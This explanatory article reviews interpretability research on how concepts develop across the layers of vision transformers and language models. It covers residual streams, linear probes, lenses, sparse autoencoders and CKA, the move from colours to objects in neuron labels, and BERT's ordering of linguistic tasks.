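# How concepts and representations change through the layers of vision transformers and language models

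## What is a layer's representation, and how are layers compared?

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers) and revises them through a stack of layers. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues proposed the design in 2017 for machine translation. It is now the usual architecture for language models, and a slightly modified version, called a vision transformer, classifies images. Small models have about a dozen layers, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96. Each layer produces an intermediate description of every word or piece of the image. Researchers record these descriptions to find out which properties of the input they contain at each depth, and whether those properties appear in the same order in different models.

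A layer is one transformer block, which consists of an attention module followed by a feedforward network. Some authors count each module as a separate layer, which doubles the number of layers. A layer's representation is the set of vectors the model holds for an input after that layer.

### One sentence and one image

Given the unfinished sentence "The dog chased the red", a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. If every word is one token, the sentence becomes five vectors. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A photograph of a dog running after a red ball, at 224 by 224 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix maps to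 a vector of the model's working width. In the 12-layer version, ViT-Base, that width is also 768.

The vision transformer then adds a learned position vector to each patch, since nothing else marks where in the image the patch came from. It also puts one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), at the front of the sequence, so the photograph enters the first layer as 197 vectors. The CLS token starts out the same for every image and picks up information from the patches as it passes through the layers. The classifier at the end uses only the CLS token's final state.

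From here on the two models work in nearly the same way. The attention module moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, gives a raw score. Softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output at each position is the weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. ViT-Base has 12 per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. At the word "red", one head might put most of its weight on "chased" and another on "dog", which would add information from both words to the vector at "red". A token in a GPT-style model can attend only to itself and earlier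 tokens, while a patch in a vision transformer can attend to all patches.

The feedforward network handles each position separately. In ViT-Base it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768.

Both modules add their output to the vector they started from; neither overwrites it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update in steps that combine to

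h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) stands for the vectors entering layer l, a(l) for the attention output and m(l) for the feedforward output. The feedforward network takes h(l) + a(l) as its input, so it can already use what attention has brought in. Each module works from a normalised copy of the vectors, rescaled to a standard size, while the sum itself runs on unscaled. This running sum is the residual stream. Written out over all L layers it is

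h(L) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + … + a(L−1) + m(L−1)

The stream at any depth is thus the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their analysis on this point in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. No layer has to copy earlier information to preserve it, because something written at layer 2 is still in the sum at layer 10 unless a layer in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. *Talking Heads* traced one mechanism in two language models and found that early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, where later layers read them.

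To test the role of the addition, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, trained vision transformers without it in one chosen layer. The representations before and after that layer then had very little in common, and performance fell by 4% when the layer was in the middle of the stack. Even with the addition, an early contribution still makes up a smaller share of the stream as the stream grows. Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth with depth in Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta.

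After the last layer, the language model normalises the vector at "red" and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and "ball" is presumably one of the more likely next tokens. The vision transformer instead passes its CLS vector to a classifier.

For one photograph, a single layer's representation is a table of 197 rows and 768 columns. Most studies reduce it to one vector per input. Some use the CLS token's vector. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) instead averages over the patches or text tokens and leaves out CLS, partly because some of its models have none. The choice can change whether a study finds the image's class in the last layer, because a patch vector could lack it even when the CLS token in the same model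 contains it. In vision transformers with a CLS token, Raghu and colleagues found that individual patch vectors from the higher layers worked poorly for classifying the image, probably because they stay tied to their own location in it.

### From local to global, by design or by training

The older standard in computer vision is the convolutional network, in which each unit computes its value from a small window of the layer below, often three by three positions. If the network uses only these windows, a unit after n layers depends on a square of the image 2n + 1 pixels wide, so spanning a 224-pixel image would take 112 layers. Real networks need fewer because they shrink the image between stages. Either way, the wiring forces the network to go from local to global, since no unit in the first few layers can respond to a whole dog that fills the frame.

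A vision transformer has no such restriction. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance across the image over which each attention head gathers information. In the lowest layers, some heads already covered most of the image while others stayed close to their own patch, and the distances grew with depth. Raghu and colleagues saw the same mixture in vision transformers trained on some 300 million images. When they trained the larger models only on ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, the early layers did not develop local heads and the models performed much worse. Training therefore produces early attention to local detail, given enough data. If a vision transformer represents edges before objects, that is a finding about what it learned.

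The architecture still imposes some order. The patches are small squares from the start, and the feedforward networks never mix positions. Information also flows only upwards, as Csordás and colleagues spell out for language models, so a computation that needs the result of another has to come later in the stack. But this fixes only the order of dependent steps, not the depth at which any of them happens or whether the model performs them at all.

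### Training objectives

What a model learns also depends on its training objective, the task its developers train it to do. The original vision transformer has a supervised objective, so it learns to predict labels that people have attached to images. BERT, a language model from 2018, has a masked objective and learns to fill in hidden parts of a text. The GPT models are autoregressive, which means they learn to predict the next token. DINOv2, an image model, belongs to a contrastive or self-distilled group that needs no labels. It learns to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture.

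The training objective affects the final layers most directly, because their output is used to perform the task. GPT's last vector must separate likely next words from unlikely ones, and a supervised vision transformer's must separate classes. A comparison of GPT with the original vision transformer is hard to interpret because the two differ in both data and objective. Models such as AIMv2, an image model with an autoregressive objective, help separate the two effects.

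### Finding a concept in a layer

A linear probe is the simplest way to test whether a layer contains a concept. The researcher freezes the model, runs labelled inputs through it, records the vectors at one layer and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from them. Accuracy on new inputs measures how well a weighted sum of the activations separates, say, photographs with a ball from photographs without one. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve over depth. Raghu and colleagues used ten training images per class and a regression with an exact solution, which keeps the probe simple and requires little compute. Researchers choose a simple probe because a powerful classifier might compute the concept from more basic information in the activations, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence about the layer. However, a linear probe can miss a concept that the model stores in a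 nonlinear form.

High accuracy shows that a concept can be read from a layer, but the model may never use that concept. The residual stream makes this quite likely, because anything a layer writes stays in the sum by default, even if no later layer uses it. A language model could carry the colour of the ball to its last layer without the colour affecting the next word.

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, needs no labels. It skips the remaining layers and applies the language model's own final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate layer, which gives a provisional next-token prediction at every depth. This can work because all layers add to the same stream, but a model may use different directions for the same purpose at different layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for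 BLOOM and GPT Neo, and attributes this partly to features whose form changes from layer to layer. The tuned lens addresses this by first passing each layer's vector through a learned correction. An early layer that is unreadable under the logit lens may therefore still contain a good prediction in another format.

Probes and lenses both start from a list that someone has drawn up, of concepts in one case and vocabulary items in the other. A sparse autoencoder starts without one. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

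h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary entries, or features, and the f's are measures of how strongly each feature is present. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. The dictionary is much larger than the vector because the stream may carry many more signals than it has dimensions. Each layer's feedforward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. They suggest that the signals travel in superposition, as overlapping directions that share the same coordinates, in which case a single coordinate may not mean anything by itself. People name the features after training by looking at the inputs on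 which they are strong, but some features don't correspond to anything that has a name.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene. One way is ablation, which means disabling a part of the model and measuring what changes. Csordás and colleagues skip layer s by setting h(s+1) equal to h(s), then compare each later layer's contribution, h(l+1) − h(l), with what it was before. They divide the size of the difference by the size of the original contribution, so the result is zero for a layer that does not depend on layer s at all. They also record the change in the output probabilities, because a layer can affect the answer even if no other layer builds on it. In a second kind of ablation, they replace the stream at one token with an average over many examples, which removes the information specific to that token. But skipping a layer gives later layers inputs unlike those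 in training, and some of the damage may come from that mismatch alone.

### Comparing whole layers with CKA

None of these tools shows how similar two layers are overall. Comparing them number by number is no use, because the layers may differ in width, and two separately trained networks have no reason to keep the same information in the same neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare relations between inputs instead: if one layer places two photographs close together and a third far off, does the other layer do so too? Their score, centred kernel alignment or CKA, has become one of the most widely used in the field, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). (Other measures describe the shape of a single layer's cloud of vectors, among them intrinsic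 dimension, the number of coordinates needed locally to describe it.)

Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, and Y the corresponding table for another layer and the same inputs. Subtract from every column its mean. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

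An example with three inputs and one neuron per layer shows how the score works. If the centred activations are (−1, 0, 1) in one layer and (−2, 0, 2) in the other, their dot product is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, their dot products with themselves are 2 and 8, and the score is 4² / (2 × 8) = 1. Both layers put the first and third inputs at opposite ends and the second in the middle, and the difference in scale doesn't affect the score. If the second layer's activations are (−1, 2, −1) instead, the dot product with (−1, 0, 1) is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the score is 0² / (2 × 6) = 0. The second layer now gives the first and third inputs the same value and the second a different one, so its activations are uncorrelated with the first layer's.

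Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them all by one constant, leaves the CKA score unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, which Kornblith and colleagues intended. They prove that a score unchanged by every invertible linear transformation can no longer tell representations apart once a layer has as many neurons as there are test inputs. But CKA can then fall even when the next module could easily undo the change. In an example with the same toy numbers, a layer has two neurons with activations (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), and a copy of the layer makes the first neuron ten times as strong. The next module could undo this by dividing one set of weights by ten, yet CKA falls from 1 to about 0.34. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that networks that represent exactly the same function can still have a low linear CKA.

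For claims about depth, the greater danger is that CKA overstates similarity. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes linear CKA as a comparison of principal components, the main directions of variation, weighted by how much variance each explains. A few strong directions can therefore determine the score. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted components from BERT's representations and found that almost all of them had to be removed before CKA showed a larger difference than it does between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA did well at matching layers in the same models: layer 7 of one copy scored as more similar to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. CKA therefore seems useful for finding which layers correspond, but a high score is poor evidence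 that their representations are the same. Small samples also raise the score, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, and an unbiased version of the estimate removes that inflation.

Even a correct similarity score of 1 shows only that two representations arrange the inputs in the same way, and different computations may produce similar representations. For example, if the red objects in a set of test images are also the round ones, a neuron for redness and a neuron for roundness will order the images identically. Neighbouring layers in a transformer also tend to look alike because they share most of the sum in the residual stream, even where the later layer has added something small but important.

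### Relative depth

Layer 12 is the last layer of ViT-Base but an early one in GPT-3, so comparisons between models usually use relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers. By this definition, the sixth of 12 layers is at 50%. Odonnat and colleagues instead count from zero and divide by one less than the number of layers, so the first layer is at 0%, the sixth at 45% and the last at 100%. For their CKA comparisons, Raghu and colleagues also record representations inside each block, so their layer numbers go well above the number of blocks.

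These discrepancies are small. A larger assumption behind comparing layers by relative depth is that a deeper model stretches the same process over more layers. It might instead complete the shallower model's process in the same number of layers and then add new stages. In that case, the last of ViT-Base's 12 layers would correspond to layer 12 of 32 in the larger ViT-Huge, at 38% depth. Csordás and colleagues tested the assumption on two separately trained language models from Alibaba's Qwen family by fitting linear maps from every layer of the shallower model to every layer of the deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which supports comparing by relative depth within one family of language models. Whether a language model and a vision transformer do similar processing at the same relative depth still has to be measured.

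## In what order do visual concepts appear in a vision transformer?

In the vision transformers that researchers have examined neuron by neuron, the first layers respond mostly to colours. Textures and materials are prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominate the last ones. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) has the fullest count. It compares four models that share one architecture, with 12 layers and a width of 768, but differ in their training objectives and data. They are a supervised model, DINOv2, MAE (masked autoencoder), which learned to fill in hidden patches, and CLIP, which learned to match images from the internet with their captions.

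A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers that a layer's feedforward module outputs. The labels therefore describe only what each layer adds to the residual stream. Even if no neuron in the last layer has a colour label, the residual stream may still contain colour information from earlier layers.

### How a neuron gets its label

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, designed the labelling method so that nobody has to annotate images by hand. It relies on CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network. Training pushes the two to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption, so the dot product of an image vector and a word vector measures how well the word fits the image. The method has three steps:

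1. CLIP scores every word in a list against every image in a collection. Dorszewski and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words and 113,305 images, taken from ImageNet and from Broden, a collection made for studying neurons.
2. The same images go through the model under study, and the method records one activation per neuron and image.
3. Each neuron gets the word that best fits the images on which it is most active.

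The fit of word w to neuron k is

score(w, k) = Σ log(1 + q(x) · (p(w|x) − 1)) − log p(w)

The sum runs over the neuron's 100 most activating images. p(w|x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word, out of all the words in the list, for image x. The weight q(x) falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. If p(w|x) is zero for an image, that image contributes between log 0.002 and log 0.03 instead of minus infinity, so one odd image doesn't rule a word out. The last term, p(w), is the word's average fit to all neurons in the same layer, so a word that fits many of them scores lower.

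Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on neurons whose meaning they knew. In the output layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, each neuron stands for one ImageNet class. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, the method picked the right name for 95% of the neurons. Hidden neurons have no known correct names. Among 500 they chose at random, the description was a good match for 65.5%.

Some neurons have no simple label, so Dorszewski and colleagues kept only those that scored above the mean of their layer. This left an average of 309 to 331 of the 768 neurons per layer, depending on the model. The labels of these neurons contained 1,450 different words, which the researchers sorted into nine categories.

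### From colours to objects

In all four models, colour is the largest category in the first layer and has almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials decline towards the end but do not vanish. Objects and machines, and natural elements and organisms, start small and become the largest categories in the late layers. ResNet-50 follows the same general order, with more texture in the middle layers.

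The number of different words per layer also grows, from under 100 in the early layers to about twice as many in the late ones. The number of labelled neurons hardly changes, so many neurons in the early layers must share a label. In the supervised model's first layer, 19 neurons are labelled "green", while a word in the late layers usually appears only once or twice. The repeats occur even though the score penalises words that fit many neurons in a layer.

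But 19 neurons labelled "green" may not all respond to the same thing. One might respond to dark green and another to green at the top of the picture, and the method would label both "green". The colour category contains only 45 words, against 449 for objects and machines, so there are more words to describe a layer that responds to objects. Part of the doubling may therefore reflect the English vocabulary rather than the model.

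In one check that doesn't depend on CLIP, Dorszewski and colleagues used ICNet, a network trained on human ratings of image complexity, to score the five images that most activated each neuron. Complexity rose with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again in the last. This supports the move from plain to busy images, although a busy image does not always show a more abstract concept.

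The models differ mainly in the middle and late layers. In MAE, almost half of the labelled middle-layer neurons respond to textures and materials, and the labels use the fewest different words, which seems natural for a model trained to reconstruct missing patches. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled neurons respond to activities such as golf or cooking. The paper suggests that this is because captions often describe what people are doing. In DINOv2, places and activities peak in the middle layers, and both the share of objects and the number of different words rise steeply in the last layer. The supervised model has the most different words in its labels and, like DINOv2, a high proportion of natural elements and organisms in its late layers.

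Further training on a narrow task changes the mix of concepts. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned all the transformers except MAE on photographs of 200 bird species, and separately on microscope images of eight types of blood cell. The number of different words in the late layers generally fell. After training on blood cells, the shares of colours and textures grew, while those of objects, organisms and activities shrank. Training on birds increased the share of colours, but natural elements and organisms, the category that includes birds, grew only a little on average, mostly because of CLIP. DINOv2 barely changed, yet it classified the birds best, with 87% accuracy against 84% for the supervised model and 80% for CLIP, perhaps because it already had the features it needed. The blood-cell result is harder to interpret because Dorszewski and colleagues describe only one set of probing images,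 which consists of everyday subjects and textures. A neuron that had become sensitive to one type of cell would get its label from whichever of these images activated it.

### How reliable the labels are

CLIP supplies the labels for all four models and is also one of the four. An error in how CLIP represents a word could therefore appear in every model and look like agreement between them. Oikarinen and Weng show that CLIP's associations can produce a correct label for something that is in none of the images. They labelled the output neurons of ResNet-50 using images without any dogs, and the method still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons. It also identified a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

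The method also ignores where in an image a neuron is active, which makes low-level concepts harder to detect, and it sometimes gives a higher-level label than the images justify. No common English word means "an edge at 45 degrees", so the lack of an edge category is weak evidence about what early layers do. The bias towards higher-level labels can't explain the main result, because it would produce object labels in the first layer, where colour labels are common.

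Another weakness is that the threshold is set to each layer's mean. This keeps roughly 40% of the neurons in every layer, so the count can't be used to tell whether some layers are easier to interpret than others, and more than half of each layer goes unexamined. Dorszewski and colleagues report that a fixed threshold leads to the same conclusions about the categories, but DINOv2 would then have more concepts than the other models.

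Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT sorted the words into categories, and the researchers corrected the result by hand. Each word went into exactly one category, so "orange" counts as a colour, though some neurons with that label could respond to the fruit. A few such errors would not reverse colour's decline from the largest category to almost nothing.

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found a similar order when they traced six categories of concepts through a 12-layer CLIP model, using eight image collections. Low-level concepts such as colours and textures peaked in layers 2 to 5, at 17% to 42% of the depth, and objects and activities peaked in layers 9 to 12. The curves looked much the same for all eight collections, so the order does not seem to depend on the choice of probing images. But the study covers only one model and uses the same categories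 as the four-model study, so its support is only partly independent.

### Features found with noise

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, looked for features instead of labelling neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 49,152 features for each layer of a 12-layer CLIP model, using 1.3 million images of random noise as input. To find out what a feature responds to, they searched 50,000 ImageNet photographs for those that activated it most.

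Their examples follow the familiar order. At layer 3, one feature responds to the last patch in each row and another to rough, repetitive textures like a dishrag's. Layer 4 has features for folded fabric, mesh and grass. Layer 5 has one feature for clouds and water and another for printed text, and layer 6 has features for furry dogs and cheeseburgers. By layer 12, single features pick out elephants or jack-o'-lanterns against any background. The authors chose three features to show per layer, so the examples illustrate the order but don't measure it.

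The paper interprets the elephant feature obtained from noise as a sign that the model imposes concepts on meaningless input. But some of the coherence could arise for other reasons. If a late layer already places all elephant photographs close together, many arbitrary directions in that layer would also rank them together. A stricter test added a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model processed unrelated photographs. Some features, mostly in early and middle layers, changed the model's label to their own concept for all 32 photographs in a batch, so those directions affect the output regardless of what the noise contained.

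Suresh and colleagues then trained a second set of autoencoders from different random starting values and measured what share of all the distinct features appeared in both sets. The overlap was 35% in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers. They interpret the dip as a phase in which the transformer explores many possible concepts before it settles on a few.

The experiment doesn't directly support that interpretation. Both sets of autoencoders were trained on the same frozen CLIP model, so only the autoencoders differed. The dip shows that two runs of the method divide up the middle layers differently. Those layers may hold more features than one run can find, or their features may overlap more. The training settings also varied from layer to layer, which could affect the overlap between the two runs. Because the experiment used only one transformer, it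 cannot show whether two separately trained transformers would develop different concepts in their middle layers.

The low overlap may also result from how many features the autoencoders use. In the same paper, autoencoders trained on ordinary photographs were hardly sparse, using on average between 758 and 1,142 features at once to rebuild a vector of only 768 numbers. With so many features active, very different dictionaries can rebuild the same vector equally well. If the noise autoencoders are similar, we should expect low overlap at any depth.

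The middle layers also stood out in a second experiment. When photographs were cut into 28-by-28-pixel pieces and shuffled, the number of active features at layer 6 rose from 966 to 1,004, while no other layer's count changed by more than about eight. Layer 6 is thus the most sensitive to a scrambled layout, but a 4% increase is weak evidence for a search through many concepts.

### Abstract ideas

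The neuron labels mostly name things a camera can record, such as elephants and cheeseburgers, rather than abstract concepts such as anger and chemistry. Dorszewski and colleagues found that, in every layer of every model, less than 5% of the labelled neurons had abstract labels such as "habit".

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that suggest vision transformers represent abstract concepts weakly at best. Naber and colleagues (2025) compared sets of images for abstract nouns and found that the arrangement of these sets in vision transformers matched the relations between the words somewhat better than chance. Tater and colleagues (2025) found such arrangements unstable. They also found that low-level image statistics could largely explain why images for abstract and concrete words seem to separate,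 so a model could tell the two groups apart without representing anything abstract.

Ding and colleagues propose that the models reach abstract ideas through concrete ones, the way people take a picture of fire and an upset face to mean "angry". This is metonymy, in which one thing stands for another closely related to it. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 concepts that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture, such as "chemistry", which test tubes can stand for, but not "truth". CLIP ranked the correct concept first for 74.3% of the test images. But two thirds of these images contain the concept's name in writing, so some of CLIP's accuracy probably comes from reading the name.

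To trace how CLIP arrives at a concept, the authors trained a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feedforward module's output from the module's input, so it can stand in for the module. They then worked backwards from the correct concept's score, dividing each feature's credit for that score among the earlier features that raised it. They divided the credit in proportion to the links between features, where a link is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the rate at which the later feature changes with it. To label the features, they had the language model GPT-5-nano list what is visible in each icon, then labeled each feature with the items whose presence was associated with its activation. They grouped the labels into perceptual, object, abstract and textual. Human annotators agreed with the grouping in 84.6% of the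 319 cases in which a majority of them reached a verdict.

Perceptual features have the largest share of the credit at every depth, though the shares of object, abstract and textual features grow gradually towards the output. On some paths, the features get closer in meaning to the target word, while on others the similarity stays flat, peaks early, or falls and then recovers.

Most of the credit lies in the first half of the network, with little after the seventh layer. The method may be partly responsible for this. Even if the credit moved backwards by jumping to a random earlier layer each time, it would pass through early layers more often than late ones, since an early layer can be reached from every layer above it. This bias does not affect the growing share of abstract features within each layer.

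Interventions suggest that the traced features matter. When Ding and colleagues added noise to the features that carry half the credit, the probability of the correct concept fell about sevenfold at one of the stronger noise levels. Noise in the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. This test is probably easy to pass, because about 95% of features are inactive on any given image. In a more demanding recovery test, the traced circuit could not restore the correct concept's score by itself, but together with the most active 4% of the other features it restored 98% of it. A random circuit of the same size, with the same addition, restored less than a quarter.

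The concrete features on these paths often have a recognisable relation to the idea. In a sample of 300 links, annotators classed 45.6% of those they could agree on as metonymic and found some specific relation to the target in 74.6%, compared with 22.9% for features paired with the wrong target. There is therefore fair evidence that some abstract ideas are available at CLIP's output and that the model reaches them through concrete cues. This evidence is limited to icons, which are simpler than photographs and follow conventions such as fire for anger. The test did not include ideas without a conventional picture.

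DINOv2 showed a similar pattern across layers, but it has no text network and so no vector for the word "angry". The target had to be built from image features instead, in one version by averaging the vectors of all the icons for a concept. A circuit that leads to this average explains why one anger icon resembles the others, which could be just because they share flames and red faces.

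## In what order do linguistic and abstract concepts appear in a language model?

In the language model BERT, probes can read a word's part of speech from earlier layers than the grammar of the sentence, and grammar from earlier layers than some kinds of meaning. In newer models, the answers to easy tasks tend to become readable in earlier layers than the answers to hard ones. Both results resemble the progression from colours to objects in vision transformers. But abstract concepts often come with harder examples, and identifying them often requires more of the text, so a concept isn't necessarily abstract just because it becomes readable in a late layer.

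### BERT and the classical pipeline

Older language software worked in stages. One program tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on, another worked out the grammar, and later ones dealt with meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether the same stages appear in the same order in BERT's layers.

They froze BERT and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. In "The dog chased the red ball", part-of-speech tagging identifies "chased" as a verb, constituent labelling identifies "the red ball" as a noun phrase, and dependency labelling identifies "ball" as the object of "chased". Semantic role labelling identifies who did what, here that the dog did the chasing. If the next sentence began with "It", coreference resolution would determine whether "It" means the dog or the ball. The remaining tasks classify named entities, relations between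 nouns, and properties of a participant, such as whether it acts on purpose. Each probe receives only the vectors at the words it labels, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have come through BERT.

Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. In one, the probe receives a weighted sum of all layers and learns the weights s(l), which are positive and add up to one. The average layer number under these weights is the task's centre of gravity:

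centre of gravity = Σ l · s(l)

In the other, they trained a separate probe for every depth l, with access to layer l and everything below it. If Δ(l) is the improvement over the probe that stops one layer earlier, then

expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

If a probe gains 10 points at layer 1, 5 at layer 2 and 5 at layer 6, the expected layer is (10 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 20 = 2.5. The sum starts at layer 1, so it leaves out what a probe can get right from the word embeddings alone, which for parts of speech is already 89% of the tags.

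In the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures gave the same order for five of the tasks: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, and then coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, although the mixing weights had several peaks, so no single layer held all the information for a task.

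The two measures point to different layers, with most of the improvement in layers 1 to 7 but the largest mixing weights in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that probes can guess many examples from shallow cues in the early layers and need the later layers only for the difficult ones. Probes solved many named-entity examples at layer 1, which gives a low expected layer, yet the mixing weights skew slightly towards the high layers. This may be why Tenney and colleagues list entities after parsing in their summary, while *What's so special about BERT's layers?* puts entities before parsing when describing the same result. Noun relations and participant properties have no clear location, because probes improved on them gradually across nearly all the layers.

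The order is also an average over many sentences, and individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers label "toronto" as a place. After probes label it as the thing that someone "smoked", the entity label changes to an organisation, the sports team. Here the semantic role helps to determine the entity type, although the entity type usually comes before the role.

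### How the choice of examples changes the order

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the measurements but disputed the conclusion. They pointed out that the tasks differ in context length, the distance between the first and last token that a label covers. A named entity is usually a few words long, but a verb and its object can be far apart. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and noun relations, the expected layer in BERT-base rose when the researchers included examples with longer contexts.

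This can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 in short contexts and 5 in long ones, while entities have 4 and 6, so entities come later at either length. But if 90% of the dependency examples are long and 90% of the entity examples are short, the averages are 4.8 for dependencies and 4.2 for entities, and dependencies seem to come later. Slobodkin and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. Entities had a higher expected layer than dependencies in every range of context lengths, yet dependencies had the higher expected layer when their contexts were at least nine tokens long and the entities' contexts were three to five tokens long.

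By varying the mix of context lengths separately for each of seven tasks, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the tasks by depth. This is a serious problem for any claim based on a single collection of examples. But seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and about 96% of those rankings never occurred, however extreme the mix, so the task itself has some influence on depth. For a fair comparison, they recommend giving both tasks the same distribution of context lengths, or comparing them separately within each range of lengths. With matched lengths, the gap between one pair of tasks shrank by 86%, while the gap between another pair grew by 1.24 layers, more than fiftyfold.

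### Easy and hard tasks in newer models

In *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), Jin, Yu and colleagues tested nine autoregressive models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 18 to 40 layers and up to 14 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe at each layer to make a yes-or-no judgement, using 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing.

Three datasets concern facts. Cities contains statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", CommonClaim contains general claims such as "A chicken has two right wings", and Counterfact contains true and false statements that are often more obscure. Four concern emotion or attitude. STSA and IMDb contain film reviews, another dataset contains sarcastic headlines, and HateEval contains hateful tweets. The last two require inference. StrategyQA contains questions such as whether a llama could give birth twice during a certain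 war. Each Coinflip question is about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone.

To measure difficulty independently of the probes, Jin and colleagues asked three other language models the same questions in ordinary prompts. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes at several depths of Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, and the average for the three prompted models.

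| Dataset | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 67% depth | Last layer | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 73.0 | 90.0 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| Cities | 59.0 | 95.0 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| STSA | 66.8 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| HateEval | 73.7 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Counterfact | 49.6 | 69.6 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 71.3 |
| StrategyQA | 51.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
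| Sarcasm | 72.3 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 86.2 | 66.0 |
| CommonClaim | 73.7 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 64.9 |
| Coinflip | 69.0 | 60.5 | 76.5 | 88.0 | 57.0 | 59.2 |

For Cities, the film reviews and sarcasm, most of the rise in accuracy happens in the first quarter of the layers. Accuracy on Counterfact levels off around the middle. On the two inference tasks, it peaks two thirds of the way up and then loses much of its gain, with Coinflip falling from 88% to 57%, not far above chance. In both LLaMA models, accuracy on the inference tasks peaks at half depth. So "deeper" here means the middle layers or somewhat later.

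Larger models in the same family tended to reach their best accuracy earlier. The family also matters, sometimes more than size. A quarter of the way through the layers, accuracy on Cities was already 94% for Gemma-2B, compared with 81% for the larger Qwen-7B.

Jin and colleagues summarise each curve with two numbers. The jumping point is the relative depth of the first layer at which accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. The converging point is meant to mark where accuracy levels off. Their formula takes the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%, which would usually be close to the end of the model. But they describe early converging points for easy tasks, so they presumably meant the start of the plateau. The jumping point can miss gradual improvement, because accuracy could climb by 5% at every layer without producing a jump.

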